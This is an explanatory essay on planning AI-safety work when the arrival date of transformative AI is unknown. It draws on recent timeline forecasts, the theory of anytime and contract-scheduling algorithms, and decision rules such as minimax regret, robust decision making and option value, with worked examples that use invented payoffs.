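# Anytime strategies for AI: planning when the arrival date of transformative AI is unknown

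## What is an anytime strategy, and why does the arrival date of AI matter to a plan?

An anytime strategy is a plan that yields something useful at short notice and gains value the longer it runs. People who work on the risks of advanced AI care about such plans because they want safeguards, laws and institutions in place before AI changes the world drastically, but they don't know when that will happen. Serious forecasts range from next year to the next century.

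The term "anytime" comes from computer science, where an anytime algorithm can be stopped at any moment and gives a better answer the longer it has run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) applied the term to Google DeepMind's safety work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches skilled people across most mental work).

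Transformative AI means AI that changes civilisation. A system that doubled the pace of scientific progress would count, and so would one able to take over if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend. The philosopher Toby Ord uses roughly this threshold in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay of March 2026. He admits that it is vague, and that people may struggle even afterwards to name the year in which AI crossed it. He uses it anyway because most plans need to produce results before that point, and the upheaval would probably disrupt any that take longer.

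A timeline distribution assigns probabilities to the possible arrival dates of transformative AI, for instance 20% within five years, 40% in the ten years after that, and the rest later or never. Lead time is the time between starting a piece of work and its first useful effect. Ord estimates that a book's lead time is about five years, including finding a publisher and the year or more before readers act on it. Carry-over is the share of work done for one arrival date that keeps its value at another. If a team writes monitoring software for the models of 2027 and can reuse half of it on the quite different models of 2035, its carry-over is 50%. A security team follows an anytime strategy if it puts crude protections around its company's models in the first month and spends every later month strengthening those protections.

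### How the date enters a plan

Suppose a project has a lead time of L years and is worth V if it takes effect before transformative AI arrives, and nothing otherwise. If F(L) is the probability that transformative AI arrives within L years, the project's expected value is V × (1 − F(L)).

After publishing *The Precipice*, Ord thought there was no longer time for another book to matter. Then he realized that he gave transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within the five years a book takes, so a new book would keep 80% of the value he would otherwise have expected from it. Losing 20% often doesn't change which option is best, since a person's best option may be several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

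The later transformative AI arrives, the less the world will resemble the one planners know. If it comes in 2028, Ord expects much the same companies, technologies and politicians as today. If it comes in 2035, the United States will be two presidential terms further on, a burst bubble may have wiped out today's leading AI companies, and China may have built a strong chip industry in response to export controls. The AI systems may also work differently, since there were no large language models nine years before Ord wrote. So work that depends on a particular official, company or model design may be very useful in 2028 but much less so in 2035, even if it is ready in plenty of time.

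### What a single date hides

The public usually hears an AI forecast as a name and a year, which leaves out the forecaster's uncertainty. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, is known for expecting AI early, and he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Ord reproduces his probability distribution for the arrival of AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such a system would exist by then, because the distribution has a long right tail. His median, the year by which he thought arrival as likely as not, was 2030, and he put 10% on dates after 2050.

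The same forecast gives 28% to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would be planning for a case that Kokotajlo thought 65% likely not to happen.

Ord's distribution for transformative AI has the same lopsided shape but is even wider. His median is 2038 and his 80% range runs from 3 years to 100 years. He thinks people who seem to disagree about timelines are often describing different parts of one distribution. Some stress that AI could transform the world in a few years, while others stress that it is more likely to take ten or twenty. Both claims are true under his distribution.

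He argues for holding a broad distribution partly because well-informed people from several fields have looked at the evidence and reached very different dates. Adopting a narrow range implies that hardly any of them could be judging the evidence better than you. His other reason is that most of these people hold broad distributions themselves. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the three curves had the same shape and overlapped a good deal. Surveys of thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 produced combined 80% ranges that stretched from years to centuries.

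The first half of that argument can be challenged because it assumes that the forecasters are about equally good. A planner with reason to trust one of them more could reasonably use a narrower range of arrival dates. The second half is harder to dispute, because even a planner who trusted Kokotajlo completely in March 2026 would have had to prepare for a range of more than twenty years.

### Where the forecasts stood in November 2026

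Since Ord wrote, the most closely watched forecasts have moved towards earlier dates, and much of the shift came from one report. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after spending eleven weeks investigating how far AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The main finding, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026), is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI, which so far works largely as an assistant to human researchers.

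Five days later the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, revised its dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use two milestones:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. All the forecasters in the group now think this will probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.
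- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They give it a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

They reached the first date by several routes. Extrapolating the recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the speed-ups that staff have reported gives mid-2028. The group's fuller model gives a median of February 2027 when limited to the runs that matched METR's estimate. That last figure deserves some suspicion because, before the METR report, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November. The forecasters say they don't yet know why the model went wrong, and that they published quickly and may have made errors.

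It is a big move by people who had been updating all year. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found measurable progress running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought Kokotajlo's median for an easier milestone, the automation of programming, forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described their timelines as only slightly shorter. By November they were reading METR's estimate as an AI-driven acceleration five months *ahead* of the scenario. (The February figure covers a basket of predictions and the November one only the speed-up from AI, so the two don't measure quite the same thing.)

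In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the same news more cautiously. He reports that Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, but he puts arrival in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under". He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also asks what people are counting down to. An AI system with certain abilities, an effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome could come on different dates, and the last of these is the real deadline for most safety plans.

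Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and disputes the trend. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in messy real work. From June to October, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than predicted by *AI 2027* or by extrapolations of METR's benchmark results.

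Naam and METR are mostly looking at different companies, so both could be right. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because, he says, Anthropic has not released equally detailed figures. METR did see inside Anthropic, but it discloses that the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, and that much of the redacted material could plausibly be read in several ways. Outsiders therefore can't check the strongest evidence for early arrival. It still seems enough to shift a good deal of probability towards 2027 and 2028, but not enough to rule out arrival in later decades.

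Some forecasters still expect transformative AI to take decades. Ord reports that Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are in between. The site's average forecast for AGI fell from about fifty years away to about five over a five-year period, and the community's estimate still covered a very wide range of dates in March 2026.

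The result of the calculation above depends heavily on which forecast is used. With Ord's numbers, a five-year project loses a fifth of its expected value. With the AI Futures numbers, a project that first produces benefits at the end of 2027, barely a year after the forecast, loses between 35 and 65% if its deadline is the arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

### Four plans, by when they pay

A planner facing this spread can plan for early arrival, plan for late arrival, divide resources between the two, or look for work that would be useful in both cases. The table uses invented values to illustrate the differences.

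| Plan | Example | Value if AI arrives early | Value if AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on early arrival | A team builds safeguards for this year's models only | 10 | 4 |
| Bet on late arrival | A professor founds a new research field | 0 | 20 |
| Portfolio | A funder splits money evenly between those two | 5 | 12 |
| Anytime plan | A team installs crude safeguards now, then improves and generalises them | 6 | 14 |

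The early bet has a carry-over of 40%, since 4 of its 10 points still count if AI arrives late. The late bet earns nothing if AI arrives early. The portfolio earns the average of the two bets in each column, which guarantees something useful whenever AI arrives, but half the effort is aimed at the wrong date.

With these values, the anytime plan has the highest expected value when the chance of early arrival is between 50% and about 71%. The late bet is best below that range and the early bet is best above it, with the anytime plan second in both cases. That makes the anytime plan attractive to someone who can't tell whether to believe Ord or Lifland, and much less attractive to someone who is sure of the date.

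The anytime plan's lead over the portfolio depends on how much of the early work carries over into the later version. If the team had to throw away code from its rushed first version, and the plan's value in the late case fell from 14 to 9, the evenly split portfolio would do better whenever the chance of early arrival was below 75%. Some work, such as a doctorate, can't take the anytime form because it is worth little when half finished.

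By Mowshowitz's test, a plan is bad if it needs more time than an arrival in 2027 would allow, or if it counts on 2027 and has no fallback if AI takes longer. Applied to each project separately, the test would rule out the new research field and the doctorate, which Ord defends as part of a community's portfolio. It makes more sense for whoever is responsible for the whole effort, such as a government or a large funder. Even then, a plan that passes may not work if AI arrives early. Mowshowitz says he has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

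### Waiting for certainty

Another option is to wait until the forecasts settle, which is sensible when they will settle in time to be useful. Ord thinks the uncertainty will very probably last until the events are upon us, when only the most hurried responses will be possible. Waiting in effect means choosing "one of the bluntest and least effective options available".

The autumn of 2026 fits his account fairly well. In August the AI Futures forecasters saw little reason to change their dates, but less than three months later they moved some of them by years. If their new forecast is right, anyone who had been waiting for that signal has about a year left before AI can replace human researchers, which is too little time to found a field, finish a doctorate or rise to a senior post in government. If Naam is right, the signal was misleading and they are still waiting for a reliable one.

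Ord warns officials against the related mistake of assuming that, because experts disagree, they can plan around any date in the experts' range. He compares this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider no eruption credible.

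## How can work be arranged so that it can be interrupted at any moment?

Planners who can't wait for the forecasts to settle need work that is useful whenever it stops. Computer scientists faced a version of this problem in the 1980s. A robot about to hit something needs a move immediately, even a clumsy one, while a robot with a clear path has time to plan a better one. Dean and Boddy (1988) and Horvitz (1987) introduced anytime algorithms for such situations, according to López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel (2014) in *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving*. Another example in that paper is a trading program that has to buy, sell or hold the instant a price changes, using whatever its simulations have found so far.

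*Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to manage systems that combine several anytime algorithms, in fields where finding the best answer is infeasible or not worthwhile. An algorithm's performance profile is the curve of result quality against running time. The standard theory assumes only that this curve never falls, but its shape matters a lot to a planner. If quality grows with the square root of time, a team that gets a quarter of its planned time still reaches half the planned quality. But the same team may have nothing to show by then if the project only works above some minimum size.

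### Interruptible and contract algorithms

A user can stop an interruptible algorithm at any moment and take the best result so far. Hill climbing, which starts from some solution and keeps making small improvements, is interruptible. A contract algorithm must know its running time in advance, and may return nothing useful if the user stops it early. López-Ortiz and colleagues give the example of dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller ones. The important entries may come last, so a half-filled table can be worthless.

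*Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) points out that contract algorithms may also be unable to use the extra time when a deadline is postponed. People still build them because they are often easier to design and maintain.

Many projects are contracts in this sense. An author who plans to write a book over five years has little to publish after three. The same author could have published a decent essay within three months, but only by planning an essay from the start.

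### The doubling schedule

Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, found a way to make any contract algorithm interruptible. The algorithm runs for 1 unit of time, then restarts and runs for 2 units, then 4, then 8, and so on. If it is interrupted, it returns the result of the longest run that has finished. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends, because that run has used almost all its time but has not yet produced a result.

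| Run about to finish | Time used | Longest finished run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

In general, just before the run of length 2^k ends, the schedule has used 2^(k+1) − 1 units of time, and its latest result comes from the run of length 2^(k−1). The ratio of the two is 4 − 1/2^(k−1), which approaches 4 as k grows. About half the time went into the unfinished run and a quarter into earlier runs that a longer one has since replaced, so only about a quarter produced the current result. The limit of 4 is the schedule's acceleration ratio, which means that a computer four times as fast could follow the schedule and still match one given the deadline at the start.

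If each run is b times as long as the last, doubling (b = 2) is the best choice. Just before the run of length b^k ends, the elapsed time is about b^(k+1)/(b − 1) and the longest finished run is b^(k−1). The ratio of elapsed time to longest finished run is therefore about b²/(b − 1). Its derivative is b(b − 2)/(b − 1)², so the ratio is smallest at b = 2, where it equals 4. With growth of only 10% per run the ratio is 12.1, because the team keeps starting again for tiny gains. With tenfold growth it is 11.1, because nearly all the time can go into a run that never finishes. Factors near 2 do almost as well as doubling, with b = 1.5 and b = 3 both giving 4.5.

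Could an irregular schedule do better? Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved that none can. Bernstein and colleagues later proved a more general result for several processors, and with one processor their argument is short:

- Let H(k) be the total time used when run k ends, so that run k has length H(k) − H(k−1).
- A schedule with acceleration ratio R must satisfy H(k+1) ≤ R × (H(k) − H(k−1)), since run k is all the planner holds until run k+1 ends.
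- Let P(k) = H(k+1)/H(k), the factor by which total time grows. Dividing the inequality by H(k) gives P(k) ≤ R × (1 − 1/P(k−1)).
- Either P stops falling at some point, or it falls for ever and settles towards a limit. In both cases there is a number c above 1 for which R ≥ c²/(c − 1), and that expression is never below 4.

Under very mild assumptions, doubling schedules are also the only ones that reach 4, according to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025). A planner who insists on that guarantee can choose only the length of the first run, which determines when every later run ends.

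The guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes that the interruption comes at the worst possible moment. With doubling, the ratio is about 2 just after a run ends and climbs steadily to 4 before the next run ends. López-Ortiz and colleagues derived a formula for the average ratio when the interruption comes at a random time. For a single project it reduces to b(b + 1)/(2(b − 1)), which is 3 for doubling and reaches its minimum of about 2.91 when the growth factor b is about 2.41. That faster growth raises the worst case only from 4 to 4.12. Since nobody is timing the arrival of transformative AI to hit a particular project at its worst moment, slightly faster growth looks reasonable, though the gain is tiny.

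Extra workers help much more. Bernstein and colleagues show that with m processors the best possible ratio is (m + 1)^((m+1)/m)/m, which is 2.6 for two processors and 1.9 for four. The comparison is still with a single processor that knows the deadline, so the improvement requires more staff. Extra tasks make the ratio worse. If one team must have a result ready for whichever of two problems comes up, the general formula of López-Ortiz and colleagues gives a ratio of 6.75.

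### What a forecast adds

So far the planner has known nothing about the date. In *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020) asked how much a forecast of the interruption helps a planner who doesn't fully trust it.

Suppose the forecast is twelve months. The planner can choose the length of the first run so that later runs of six weeks, three months and six months end at months 3, 6 and 12. The ratio is then 2 if the forecast is right, and if it is wrong the ratio still never exceeds 4, the same limit as for any doubling schedule.

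Any further improvement weakens the guarantee. Angelopoulos and Kamali show that if the worst-case ratio is r, the best possible ratio under a correct forecast is (r − √(r² − 4r))/2. Accepting a guarantee of 4.5 instead of 4 improves the result under a correct forecast from 2 to 1.5. Applied to the twelve-month forecast, the formula gives these results:

| Worst-case ratio | Growth per run | Longest finished run at month 12 | The same, just before month 12 |
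|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 4.5 | 3 | 8 months | 2.7 months |
| 5 | 3.6 | 8.7 months | 2.4 months |
| 6 | 4.7 | 9.5 months | 2 months |
| 10 | 8.9 | 10.6 months | 1.2 months |

Moving from the first row to the second is worthwhile for anyone who has reasonable trust in the forecast. It adds two months of finished work if the forecast is right and loses about ten days of it if the interruption comes slightly early. Moving from the second row to the last adds 2.6 months if the forecast is right, but more than halves the finished work the team has if the interruption comes a day early.

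The last column also shows how fragile these schedules are, since one day before the forecast date is the worst time to interrupt any of them. Angelopoulos and Kamali therefore add a buffer by aiming to finish a run somewhat before the forecast date. With a guarantee of 4 and a 10% buffer, the ratio is 2.22 if the forecast is exact and at most 2.44 if it is up to 10% off in either direction. In their simulations, with forecasts off by up to 10%, the average ratio was about 2.23 with a 10% buffer, 2.41 with a 5% buffer and 2.85 with a 30% buffer.

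Buffers don't help when the forecast is vague. A doubling schedule reaches its worst moment once in every doubling of the elapsed time, so if the plausible dates span a factor of two, they include a worst moment and the guarantee returns to 4. A forecast of two years, give or take eight months, is already that vague. AI forecasts are much vaguer. Ord's 80% range of 3 to 100 years covers five doublings.

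A planner could use the whole timeline distribution instead of a single date. Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* that for any distribution, some doubling schedule achieves a ratio of 4 ln 2 (about 2.77) or better while keeping the worst-case guarantee of 4. This ratio is the expected time until the interruption divided by the expected length of the longest finished run. The proof averages over many doubling schedules whose runs end at evenly staggered points on a logarithmic scale. Whatever the interruption date, the longest finished runs in these schedules average 1/2.77 of the available time, so for any distribution at least one schedule does that well or better. For some distributions, no schedule with a guarantee of 4 can achieve a lower ratio.

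The paper also covers a list of k candidate dates, perhaps one from each of k experts. The best ratio a planner can secure across the whole list, while keeping the guarantee of 4, is 2^(2 − 1/k) in the worst case. This ratio is 2 for one date, 2.83 for two and 3.48 for five. Experts disagree about AI, so a planner who relies on a handful of their forecasts may secure a ratio not much better than the 4 available with no forecast.

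The 2.77 result has a drawback for AI planning because it counts work that takes ten years as ten times as valuable as work that takes one. On that measure, a 10% chance of arrival in fifty years contributes as much to the expected time as certain arrival in five. Someone who thinks the first crude safeguards matter most would want a different performance profile. Zilberstein and colleagues handle that case when the planner knows both the profile and the distribution of deadlines, but Angelopoulos and Kamali note that the resulting schedule has no worst-case guarantee.

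Forecasts also change while the work is under way. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (2025) describes a case where a new forecast, predicting a later date, arrives just as a run ends, and the planner chooses a new schedule that keeps the original guarantee. During 2026 the AI Futures forecasters moved their dates earlier. A team that hears such news one year into a two-year run has to either abandon the run or risk being interrupted before it finishes.

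### How real projects differ from the model

The factor of 4 assumes that every run starts from nothing. Bernstein and colleagues mention that some algorithms save information from one run to speed up the next, and most project teams do the same. Suppose each stage of a project can carry over a share c of the previous stage's result. The ratio then becomes b(b − c)/(b − 1). The best growth factor is 1 + √(1 − c), which gives a ratio of (1 + √(1 − c))². This ratio is 4 with no carry-over, 2.9 with 50% and 1.7 with 90%. As carry-over approaches 100%, it falls towards 1, where the project is in effect interruptible. The best growth factor also falls, to 1.7 at 50% carry-over and 1.3 at 90%, so teams that can reuse more of their work should finish usable versions more often.

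Setup time raises the ratio, mostly in the early stages. Suppose a team's stages last 1, 2, 4, 8 weeks and so on, and each needs two extra weeks beforehand for approvals and hiring. Just before the eight-week stage ends, the team has spent 23 weeks and holds a four-week result, a ratio of 5.75. Just before the 64-week stage ends, the ratio has fallen to 4.4. A team with long setup times should probably begin with a longer first stage, even though that delays its first usable result.

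Perishable results are a more serious problem, because in a doubling schedule each result has to last twice as long as it took to produce. Suppose safeguards lose half their value every year as AI systems change. That rate is invented, but safeguards for one particular model design could easily decay that fast. Just before its successor is finished, a six-month result is a year old and worth three months' work. At the same point, a twelve-month result is two years old and also worth three months' work, and a two-year result is four years old and worth six weeks' work. Beyond a certain length, longer stages therefore leave the team with less just before the next result is finished, and it would do better to repeat stages of moderate length than to keep doubling.

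In the model, a result also has value only at the moment of interruption. That suits a robot, which needs its plan when it has to move. But a safeguard protects a company's AI models every month it is in place, which is a reason to make the first stages shorter than the mathematics implies.

Some work has no short version. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that no schedule has a bounded ratio if the interruption can come arbitrarily early, so the theory has to assume that at least one run finishes first. This assumption is harmless for a program whose first run takes a millisecond. But if the smallest useful version of a new research field takes five years, the guarantee only begins in year five, which doesn't help someone who expects transformative AI in 2028. Advance warning could help a little. López-Ortiz and colleagues describe a variant in which the algorithm gets a grace period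 after the interruption to finish what it is doing. But a three-month grace period would save a two-year stage only if the team had at most three months of work left.

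## What makes a plan hold up when the date is unknown?

A doubling schedule sets when one team should finish each version of its work. Funders and governments also have to choose between plans, and their choice depends on how they handle not knowing the date. They can pick the plan with the highest expected value, the plan with the smallest worst-case regret, or a plan that does acceptably well across many possible futures. These rules often lead to the same choice, but an invented example shows where they differ.

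### Three plans and two forecasts

Suppose a funder can pay for one of three plans. The sprint builds safeguards for this year's AI models. The long investment trains researchers and founds an institute. The anytime plan starts with crude safeguards and extends them every year. Their payoffs, in made-up units of good done, depend on when transformative AI arrives:

| Plan | Early arrival | Middle | Late |
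|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Long investment | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Anytime plan | 6 | 9 | 13 |

The funder consults two forecasters. One leans early and gives 60% to early arrival, 30% to the middle and 10% to late arrival. The other leans late and gives 20%, 30% and 50%. A plan's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Under the early-leaning forecast, the anytime plan's expected value is 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.1 × 13 = 7.6.

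| Plan | Early-leaning forecast | Late-leaning forecast | Even split between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 8.1 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Long investment | 4.4 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| Anytime plan | 7.6 | 10.4 | 9.0 |

A funder who gives the forecasters equal weight should choose the anytime plan, even though it isn't the best under either forecast. It is only 0.5 behind the sprint if the early-leaning forecaster is right, and 2.0 behind the long investment if the late-leaning one is.

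Anyone who uses probabilities this way should ask how different they would have to be to change the answer, as Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) advise in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. If w is the weight on the early-leaning forecast, the sprint scores 5.3 + 2.8w, the long investment 12.4 − 8w and the anytime plan 10.4 − 2.8w. The anytime plan scores highest for any w between about 38% and 91%, so the funder doesn't have to settle the argument between the forecasters as long as neither is clearly right.

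The result is more sensitive to how much flexibility reduces the plan's payoffs. Code that has to work on future models takes longer to write, and a team that keeps releasing usable versions spends time on releases. For the evenly split funder, the anytime plan scores 9.0 and the long investment 8.4, so the long investment is better if flexibility lowers the anytime plan's payoffs by more than about 7%. If it lowers them by more than about 17%, either the sprint or the long investment beats the anytime plan for any weighting of the two forecasts.

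### Minimising the largest regret

Regret is the gap between what a plan achieves in a scenario and what the best plan for that scenario would have achieved. The statistician L. J. Savage described a rule, usually called minimax regret, that selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The funder can apply it to arrival dates, or treat each forecast as a scenario and compare expected values.

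| Plan | Regret if early | If middle | If late | Largest across dates | Largest across forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 0 | 3 | 17 | 17 | 7.1 |
| Long investment | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 3.7 |
| Anytime plan | 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 2.0 |

The anytime plan has the smallest maximum regret either way, and the funder can work this out without deciding how much to trust each forecaster. This helps a committee whose members will never agree on a date. According to Lempert and colleagues, Savage offered minimizing maximum regret as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about the probabilities and who all accept that some strategies would keep even the largest loss tolerable.

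He also listed its faults, several of which appear in this example. The rule ignores how likely each date is, so the anytime plan's regret of 7 under late arrival counts in full even if late arrival has only a 1% chance. The ranking can also depend on which other plans are on the list. Suppose we add a fourth plan that yields 25 if AI arrives late and nothing otherwise. The anytime plan's largest regret then rises to 12, which is worse than the long investment's 10, although neither plan has changed.

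Splitting the budget shows another weakness of choosing a plan by its maximum regret. If payoffs scale with spending, a funder who puts 37% into the sprint and 63% into the long investment gets about 3.7 under early arrival, 7.3 under middle arrival and 13.7 under late arrival. The largest regret across dates is then 6.3, lower than the anytime plan's 7. But compared with the anytime plan, this portfolio loses 2.3 points under early arrival and 1.7 under middle arrival, and gains 0.7 under late arrival. Its expected value for the evenly split funder is 7.8 instead of 9.0. Few funders would want that trade, so maximum regret is probably more useful for finding a plan's weak spot than for making the final choice.

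### Testing plans against many futures

Robust decision making is meant for what Lempert and colleagues call deep uncertainty, where people don't know, or can't agree on, how the relevant system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. AI timelines meet at least the first two conditions, since forecasters disagree about what drives progress and about the probabilities.

Choosing the best forecaster in advance is hard. In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 well-known commentators to describe American life in the 1990s. One foresaw businesses communicating by electric transmission, and another expected three hours to count as a long day's work. Some forecast reasonably well, but nobody could have known at the time which ones would. Lempert and colleagues conclude that planners should test their strategies against a large and varied set of futures, even though most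 of them will prove wrong.

The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The planners list the actions open to them, the uncertainties outside their control, the measures by which different parties would judge success, and the ways in which all of these may be related.
2. A computer model generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining one possible future with one strategy.
3. The planners propose a strategy that looks robust, meaning that its regret stays small across a wide range of futures and measures of success.
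4. The computer searches for plausible futures in which the strategy fails.
5. The planners change the strategy and search again.

Probabilities are more helpful later, when only a few important uncertainties are left. Lempert and colleagues would rather include some impossible futures than leave out one that matters, because planners can discard an impossible future once it starts to affect the result. For AI, that means keeping both 2027 and 2060 as possible arrival dates, even if the planners find one of them far-fetched.

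In the invented example, a funder who wants at least 5 points whenever AI arrives can choose only the anytime plan, because the sprint scores 3 if AI arrives late and the long investment scores 0 if it arrives early. If the funder wants at least 7, no plan qualifies. The minimum can therefore determine which plans qualify, and a planner can easily set it to suit a favourite plan.

Relative regret divides each regret by the best available payoff, which avoids the need for a fixed minimum. The anytime plan never falls more than 40% short of the best available payoff, while the sprint can fall 85% short and the long investment 100%. The long investment therefore has the worst maximum relative regret, although the sprint had the worst maximum absolute regret. A planner who cares about the total good done should use absolute regret, while relative regret suits someone who wants a decent share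 of whatever is achievable in each case.

Robust strategies are often adaptive, meaning that planners design them to change as news comes in. When Lempert and colleagues tried their method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, they found that no fixed strategy was robust, so they turned to one with a "safety valve". *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes such a valve for climate policy, which ensures that emissions fall without the reductions becoming too expensive. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied the same approach to the US military's mix of munitions and found one strategy that was robust over a wide range of futures. Both results come from simulations, so they show how the strategies fared in futures the modellers thought to include. They are weaker evidence that such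 plans turn out well in the real world.

### What keeping a choice open is worth

Option value is what a planner gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. It depends on how hard a decision is to undo and whether useful information arrives in time. Firms already try to quantify it. Lempert and colleagues mention real options analysis, which values factories and research projects with tools first developed for financial options.

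To see how this affects the three plans, suppose the funder starts one of them and learns a year later which forecaster was right. The funder can then switch plans at a cost measured in the same units as the payoffs. With each forecaster equally likely to be right, the expected values are:

| Cost of switching | Start with the sprint | Start with the long investment | Start with the anytime plan |
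|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.25 | 10.25 | 10.25 |
| 1 | 9.75 | 9.75 | 9.5 |
| 2.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 8.25 | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| Switching impossible | 6.7 | 8.4 | 9.0 |

When switching costs 1, a funder who starts with the sprint keeps 8.1 if the early-leaning forecaster was right. If not, the funder moves to the long investment and gets 12.4 − 1 = 11.4. The average is 9.75, slightly better than starting with the anytime plan. So if switching costs little and the funder soon learns which forecaster was right, it makes sense to bet on one date and switch if the bet was wrong. The anytime plan is the best start only when switching costs more than 2.5, or when the funder learns which forecaster was right too late to act on it.

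AI planning seems closer to the bottom rows of the table. A funder who has hired professors on long contracts can't get most of the money back. News about the arrival date may also come too late, since Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is almost here.

The table assumes the same switching cost for every plan, but an anytime plan may have a lower one because its finished versions are still useful. If the switching cost is 1 for the anytime plan and 4 for the sprint and the long investment, the anytime plan scores 9.5, the sprint 8.25, and the long investment 8.4. The anytime plan's option value is then 0.5, because it scores 9.0 without switching.

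A funder can also keep every option open by starting nothing. Suppose a year's delay takes a third off every plan's score under the early-leaning forecast and nothing off under the late-leaning one. Waiting then scores the average of 5.4 and 12.4, which is 8.9, slightly less than the anytime plan scores without any news. That result assumes the funder is certain to learn the truth within a year, and waiting would do considerably worse if the forecasters still disagreed by then.

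### Features to look for in a plan

A planner who can't estimate payoffs can still check for the features that produced these results. One is early partial results, which matter most if AI arrives early. For the evenly split funder, the anytime plan loses its lead if its payoff under early arrival drops from 6 to below 4.5. A plan that spends its first two years on design documents would probably fail this test, however flexible it becomes afterwards.

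High carry-over matters if AI arrives late. The anytime plan also loses its lead if its late payoff drops from 13 to below 11, which could happen if each new generation of AI models forced the team to start again.

Carry-over could also make the sprint a better plan than it looks. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, direct work aimed at early arrival builds a research community that could move on to other problems if AI takes longer. If that raised the sprint's late payoff from 3 to about 11, the sprint would beat the anytime plan for the evenly split funder, though it would then effectively be an anytime plan itself. But Forethought adds that some work for late arrival can't be put off without some loss. A team that spends ten years patching one product after another may not have trained anyone for other work.

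How easily a plan can be reversed depends mostly on contracts and design. Short leases, renewable posts and software that other teams can reuse all make it easier to switch. They may also reduce what the plan achieves, because good candidates tend to prefer permanent jobs, so a planner has to weigh that loss against the added flexibility.

Triggers are measurable signs, fixed in advance, that start a prepared action. A firm that tries a product in a test market is using a trigger if it has decided beforehand what sales figure would lead it to expand. Lempert and colleagues describe a planning method that combines actions to shape the future, hedges in case things go badly, and "signposts" that planners monitor to see when to change the mix. In AI planning, a funder could use a trigger to decide when to expand a small programme, or when to drop long-term work and concentrate on the next few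 months.

A trigger for an expensive change of plan has to be reliable to be worth following. Suppose the funder starts with the anytime plan, can switch to the long investment at a cost of 1, and sees a sign that the late-leaning forecaster is right. If the sign has a probability q of being correct, switching gives 12.4q + 4.4(1 − q) − 1 and staying gives 10.4q + 7.6(1 − q). Switching is better only when q is above about 81%. The AI Futures forecasters moved some of their dates by years within three months in 2026, so a published forecast on its own probably isn't reliable enough to trigger an expensive change. A trigger for a cheap, reversible action can be much less reliable and still be worth following.

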